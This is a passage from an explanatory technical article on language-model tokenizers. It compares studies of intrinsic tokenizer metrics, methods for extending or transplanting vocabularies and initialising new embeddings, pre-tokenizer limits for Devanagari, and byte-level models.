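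This makes small models most useful to a developer where the choice of tokenizer matters most. But the experiment has only six tokenizers and one run of each, and its large models are small by current standards. It is also hard to draw a simple rule from the ranking, because Phi-3-mini's tokenizer, with only 32,000 entries learned mainly from English, came second, ahead of the larger and more multilingual cl100k.

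### Two findings on prediction

Two studies from October 2026 seem to disagree about intrinsic metrics. Meister and colleagues, who trained the 54-tokenizer set, found that nine metrics could predict which of two tokenizers would give lower BPB in 89% of pairs. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, tested 29 metrics and found none that consistently predicted model performance.

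| | Meister and colleagues | Lopardo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they predicted | BPB | Scores on benchmark tasks |
| Metrics | Nine together, measured in each language | 29, one or two at a time |
| Models | One design, 1.27 billion parameters | 159 models in three sets, 130 million to about 1 billion parameters |
| Vocabulary size | About 128,000 | 259 to about 256,000 |
| Main result | 89% of pairs in the right order | Strongest correlation 0.27 |

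Meister and colleagues used a logistic model to predict which of two tokenizers will have the lower BPB from the differences between their metrics. They tested it on families of closely related tokenizers left out of the fitting. With one value of each metric per tokenizer, it got 73.5% of pairs right for average BPB over 31 languages, compared with 50% for guessing. With a separate value for each language, it got 89.0%. It was also more accurate than ranking the tokenizers by training smaller models with them.

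Lopardo and colleagues combined three sets of models: the *TokSuite* models, an English-only set, and a new set that varies vocabulary size in five languages. Within each set, the models differ only in their tokenizers. The tokenizer did affect scores, with average accuracy in *TokSuite* differing by 4.5 points between the best and worst tokenizers. But a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variance in scores, and no pair of metrics explained more than 9%. Nearly every metric correlated positively with some tasks and negatively with others.

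Much of the disagreement comes from whether the metrics are used to predict BPB or task scores. TokEval shows this most directly, because Meister tested one set of metrics and tokenizers against both, and Rényi efficiency predicted BPB far better than it predicted task scores. BPB and task scores are only weakly linked across tokenizers, so a metric that predicts one well may not predict the other. Small models also score near chance on many tasks, but Lopardo and colleagues got similar results after excluding those tasks. The choice of target still cannot be the whole explanation. When Meister and colleagues compared tokenizers within each language, eight of the nine metrics in the 54-tokenizer study were also related to accuracy on a multilingual grammar test.

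Combining metrics may also matter. Lopardo and colleagues never tried more than two at once. Nine metrics in 31 languages give 279 numbers per tokenizer, which is a lot to fit with only 54 tokenizers. Holding out whole families of tokenizers guards against memorizing individual ones, but the held-out tokenizers still have about 128,000 vocabulary entries, and nearly all were trained on similar text.

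The range of models is therefore the more serious limit on the optimistic result. Lopardo and colleagues introduced a metric that scores whether tokens look like natural units of language. In *TokSuite*, its correlation with English performance was −0.85, stronger than any earlier metric's, but in the opposite direction from what they expected. In their new set of models, the correlation disappeared. A formula that works within one design may also fail elsewhere, and the 54-tokenizer study tested only one design.

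Fitting the formula also requires trained models. Once Meister and colleagues had these, they could rank a new tokenizer without more training, but a developer with a different vocabulary size or mix of languages would need new models or have to hope the old formula still applied.

The compression rate needs particular caution because, under a fixed token budget, it also determines how much text the model trains on. Meister and colleagues used four methods to estimate and remove the effect of the extra text, and compression significantly predicted BPB under only one of them. A high compression rate is still valuable to a developer who pays per token, whatever its effect on quality.

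### Adding entries to an existing vocabulary

If the tests show that an existing model needs too many tokens for a language, the developer can add entries to the model's vocabulary. In the older method, the developer trains a second tokenizer on the new language and appends the entries that the first one lacks. Some of those entries are never used, because BPE applies its merges in a fixed order. If the old merges split "information" into "inform" and "ation", adding "infor" and "mation" does not change the split.

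*Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* instead continues the original training:

1. Encode a sample of the new text with the existing tokenizer.
2. Count adjacent pairs of tokens within each chunk.
3. Merge the most frequent pair, add the result to the vocabulary, and put the new merge at the end of the list.
4. Recount, and repeat until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.

With this method and a sample of program code, five more merges could make "return" a single token in the toy tokenizer, while "lowest" would still be split into "low" and "est". Across 70 languages, adding 32,000 entries to Qwen2.5's vocabulary this way gave 9.6% better compression than the older method. For Llama 3, the gain was 2.7%. On 10,000 documents in each language, an average of 7% of the entries added to Qwen2.5 went unused, compared with 21% under the older method.

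Developers can remove entries to make room, but removing the rarest entries first can break the merges. In the toy corpus, "es" and "lo" never appear as tokens, yet the tokenizer needs them to build "est" and "low". A safer method removes only entries that no other entry depends on. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* used this method to cut up to 80,000 of the 128,000 entries from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with no visible loss on Estonian and English tasks.

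### Starting vectors for the new entries

Each new entry also needs a vector. The common solution is to average the vectors of the old tokens that the new one replaces:

new vector = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) ÷ N

The vector for "return" would start as the average of six single-byte vectors. An average ignores order, so "dog" and "god" would start with identical vectors if both replaced three single letters. Smith and colleagues at Liquid AI claim only that averaging is a sensible starting point. When they extended LFM2's vocabulary, 63,151 entries kept their old vectors and 61,866 started from averages of up to 64 pieces. They prefer the average to the sum because it keeps new vectors about the same length as the old ones.

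The idea predates current models. Mosin, Samenko and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Tuning Transformers*, gave a BERT model trained on Wikipedia a new vocabulary for each of three classification tasks and called the method vocabulary transfer. These are their results for detecting extremely partisan news with 32,000 entries:

| Vocabulary | Network | Starting vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Pretrained | Pretrained | 86.4% |
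| New | Random | Random | 87.0% |
| New | Pretrained | Random | 89.2% |
| New | Pretrained | Averaged | 89.7% |

Averaging accounted for only 0.6 points of the 3.3-point gain. The model gained the other 2.7 points with random initial vectors, so the new vocabulary mattered more than the choice of initial vectors. On the other two tasks, the total gains at this vocabulary size were 0.4 and 1.3 points.

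*Vocabulary Transfer for Biomedical Texts* (Mosin and Yamshchikov, 2022) reports gains of up to ten points on medical text. The gain depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. When they sorted medical texts by type of illness, the new vocabulary added between 1.4 and 2.2 points at the highest learning rate and between 6.8 and 20.9 at the lowest. The original model was probably far from fully trained at the lowest rate, so much of the larger gain may reflect faster learning rather than a better final model. Copying only the vectors of shared tokens worked almost as well as averaging.

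Most later studies have kept simple averaging and treated the starting vectors as a minor choice, according to *Beyond Initialization Loss* (2026). Smith and colleagues found that the text used for further training mattered a lot. When they trained the extended model mostly on English, its multiple-choice scores held up, but its scores on tasks that require writing fell broadly. A more multilingual mixture removed the problem.

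### When extension pays off

*Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* tested the whole procedure on Estonian. It removed 16,000 entries from Llama 3.2's vocabulary, added 16,000 for Estonian, and continued training on 24 billion characters, half Estonian and half English. A copy with the original tokenizer trained on the same text. These are the results for the three-billion-parameter model:

| | Original tokenizer | Changed tokenizer |
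|---|---|---|
| Estonian bytes per token | 2.64 | 4.46 |
| English bytes per token | 4.86 | 4.86 |
| Training tokens | 7.2 billion | 5.3 billion |
| Translation into Estonian (COMET score) | 0.835 | 0.822 |
| Estonian reading comprehension | 52.9% | 48.7% |
| Estonian commonsense reasoning | 70.4% | 71.8% |

The last two scores have margins of error of three to four points. The one-billion-parameter version showed no clear difference in quality. Changing the tokenizer therefore did not produce a better model, but it cut training time by 26%, and the model will need about 41% fewer tokens for Estonian when it is used. A developer who already planned to continue training in Estonian saves money from the start.

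Liquid AI's case was different because the company trained on an extra trillion tokens, largely to repair the model after the change. If training on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing one when the model is in use, the change saves as much computation as the extra training used once the model has handled Hindi text that would have taken roughly five trillion tokens with the old vocabulary. The company bears the expense of training, but the savings in processing go to its users' devices. Smith and colleagues estimate that the devices produce Hindi, Vietnamese and Thai text 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast, even after allowing for the larger vocabulary.

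With little training text, extension can make a model worse. Chaudhary (2026), in *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, continued training Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B on one gigabyte of Nepali and one of English. Contrary to the study's main hypothesis, the copies with the original tokenizers had the lowest BPB on held-out Nepali under every recipe. The Estonian experiment, with about 24 billion characters, came out roughly even, and Liquid AI's model matched or exceeded its old scores after a trillion tokens. The three experiments used different models and languages, but together they suggest that new entries need a lot of text to become useful. A developer with only a few gigabytes would do better to keep the tokenizer and train on the new language.

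### Limits set by the splitting rules

Chaudhary's study also found a problem that new entries cannot fix. The splitting rules of Llama 3 and Qwen3 keep runs of letters together but start a new chunk at each vowel sign in Devanagari, the script used for Nepali and Hindi, because Unicode classifies these signs as combining marks rather than letters. The rules therefore split the two-word Nepali phrase for "government of Nepal" into six chunks, which no merge can join.

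A developer can measure the limit without training anything. Every chunk needs at least one token, so the number of Nepali tokens per English token cannot fall below

lowest possible premium = Nepali chunks ÷ English tokens

On 1,012 parallel sentences, Llama 3's tokenizer has a premium of 2.58 for Nepali. Its limit is 2.19, so new merges can remove at most 15% of its Nepali tokens. Qwen3's tokenizer could improve much more, from 4.42 to 2.17. Ten published extensions of Llama and Qwen models for six scripts all stopped within 4% of their limits. Other developers' tokenizers have the same restriction because they copied the rules. Of 33 released tokenizers that Chaudhary checked, 13 keep only letters together.

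The repair is to change the rules so that marks stay with the letters around them, and then train new merges. With 32,000 new merges, the premium for Nepali fell to 1.01, and the tokenizer needed about 54% fewer Nepali tokens than one with the same number of new merges under the old rules. Text without combining marks or Devanagari characters, including plain English and code, keeps the same tokens. However, in one version of a widely used library, the Qwen tokenizer loader silently restores the old rules, so a developer has to check the token counts after loading.

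After training on the same text, the repaired version had worse (higher) Nepali BPB than ordinary extension, by 0.025 for Llama and 0.012 for Qwen, although it took 26% fewer steps. When Chaudhary repeated about 35% of the data to match the number of steps, the repaired version was 0.010 better for Qwen but still 0.012 worse for Llama. The repair is therefore mainly a way to make a model faster and cheaper for languages like Nepali. Chaudhary did not test whether it lets a model generate text of equal quality faster.

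### Taking another model's vocabulary without training

Sometimes a developer needs a particular vocabulary, for example so that a small model can draft text for a large one. Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, describe how to give a model another model's vocabulary without any training. Tokens that both vocabularies share keep their vectors. For each of the others, the method looks at the donor, the model that already has the token:

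1. Find the shared token whose vector in the donor best matches the new token's vector.
2. Work out how much of the new vector this match accounts for, and subtract it.
3. Find the shared token that best matches what remains, recalculate all the weights, and repeat until there are, say, 64 shared tokens.
4. In the receiving model, add up the vectors of the same shared tokens with the same weights.

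The Portuguese word " várias" ("several"), for instance, became a mixture of " varias", " varios", " diversas", " various" and a few others. The method assumes that the two models arrange their tokens in similar patterns, so that a mixture calculated for one also works in the other. For about 41,000 tokens, the calculation took 38 seconds on one H100 chip with eight shared tokens and 74 seconds with 32.

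The results depend on how each tokenizer treats numbers. Mistral NeMo and Qwen 2.5 split numbers into single digits, while Llama 3 uses groups of up to three digits.

| Model | New tokenizer | MMLU, before and after | GSM8K, before and after | BPB on Wikipedia text, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo 12B | Llama 3's | 64.5% → 62.2% | 55.9% → 14.6% | 0.530 → 0.742 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral NeMo's | 72.0% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 78.0% | 0.585 → 0.678 |

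With Llama 3's tokenizer, Mistral NeMo kept most of its general knowledge but lost most of its ability to solve school mathematics problems. It had never learned to calculate with that tokenizer's three-digit tokens. The models often gave single-digit answers to problems that needed longer ones. Qwen's digit rules did not change, and it lost much less. For Qwen, the method did no better on GSM8K than giving every new token the same average vector, which scored 79.0%, so matching the digit rules mattered more than choosing the vectors carefully.

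A third test is to swap the tokenizer and check benchmark scores, but these may barely depend on the new tokens. A one-billion-parameter Llama model kept almost all of its MMLU score with Qwen 2.5's tokenizer, and it did just as well when every new token had a vector of zeros. The two vocabularies share 86% of their tokens, including nearly all those in the English benchmarks, so few benchmark tokens were new. Two billion tokens of further training cut the model's BPB after the swap from 0.716 to 0.673, close to the original 0.661.

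A developer who only wants a better fit should not use this method alone. The increase of 0.21 BPB for Mistral NeMo is several times the 0.039 that Meister and colleagues measured for training a multilingual model's tokenizer on English alone, although the models and test texts differ. The method makes more sense for a drafting model, whose mistakes reduce speed rather than accuracy. It can also supply starting vectors for a developer who will train further, provided both tokenizers split numbers the same way.

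### Models without a fixed vocabulary

With a byte-level model, a developer doesn't have to choose a vocabulary. The model can represent any character and has no entries left over from someone else's corpus, but it has to process a much longer sequence. The main question since 2024 has been how to reduce the computation this requires.

One approach groups bytes inside the network. The Byte Latent Transformer uses a small model to estimate how uncertain the next byte is, and starts a new group where the uncertainty is high. The main network then works on groups instead of single bytes. According to the summary in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026), the Byte Latent Transformer could match models that use tokens in tests with matched computation, with models of up to eight billion parameters and 4 trillion bytes of training text.

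Wang and colleagues instead keep every byte separate throughout the network. To reduce computation, they use sparse experts, a design in which each byte activates only some of the model's parameters.

*Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) reports that byte models consistently fall behind token-based models in training efficiency and on downstream tasks, and that nobody has established which property of tokens gives the advantage. The paper tries to find out by reproducing the effects of tokens one at a time in byte models. The byte model in *TokSuite* had the second-lowest score on unaltered questions, but it had trained on less than half as much text as any other model.

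A model that processes each byte separately would still do almost four times as much work for Shan as for English, though the gap is much smaller than with cl100k. Grouping bytes might narrow it further if the model learns to form longer groups in Shan.

Switching to bytes is rarely worthwhile for a developer with a finished model, since it gives up much of what reuse was meant to save. It makes more sense when training from scratch for text that no existing vocabulary covers well, or for input full of typing errors and unusual characters. Testing bytes takes more work than testing a tokenizer, because Meister points out that most intrinsic metrics mean little at the byte level. The compression rate of single bytes, for example, is always 1, so the developer has to train a model to find out how well bytes work.
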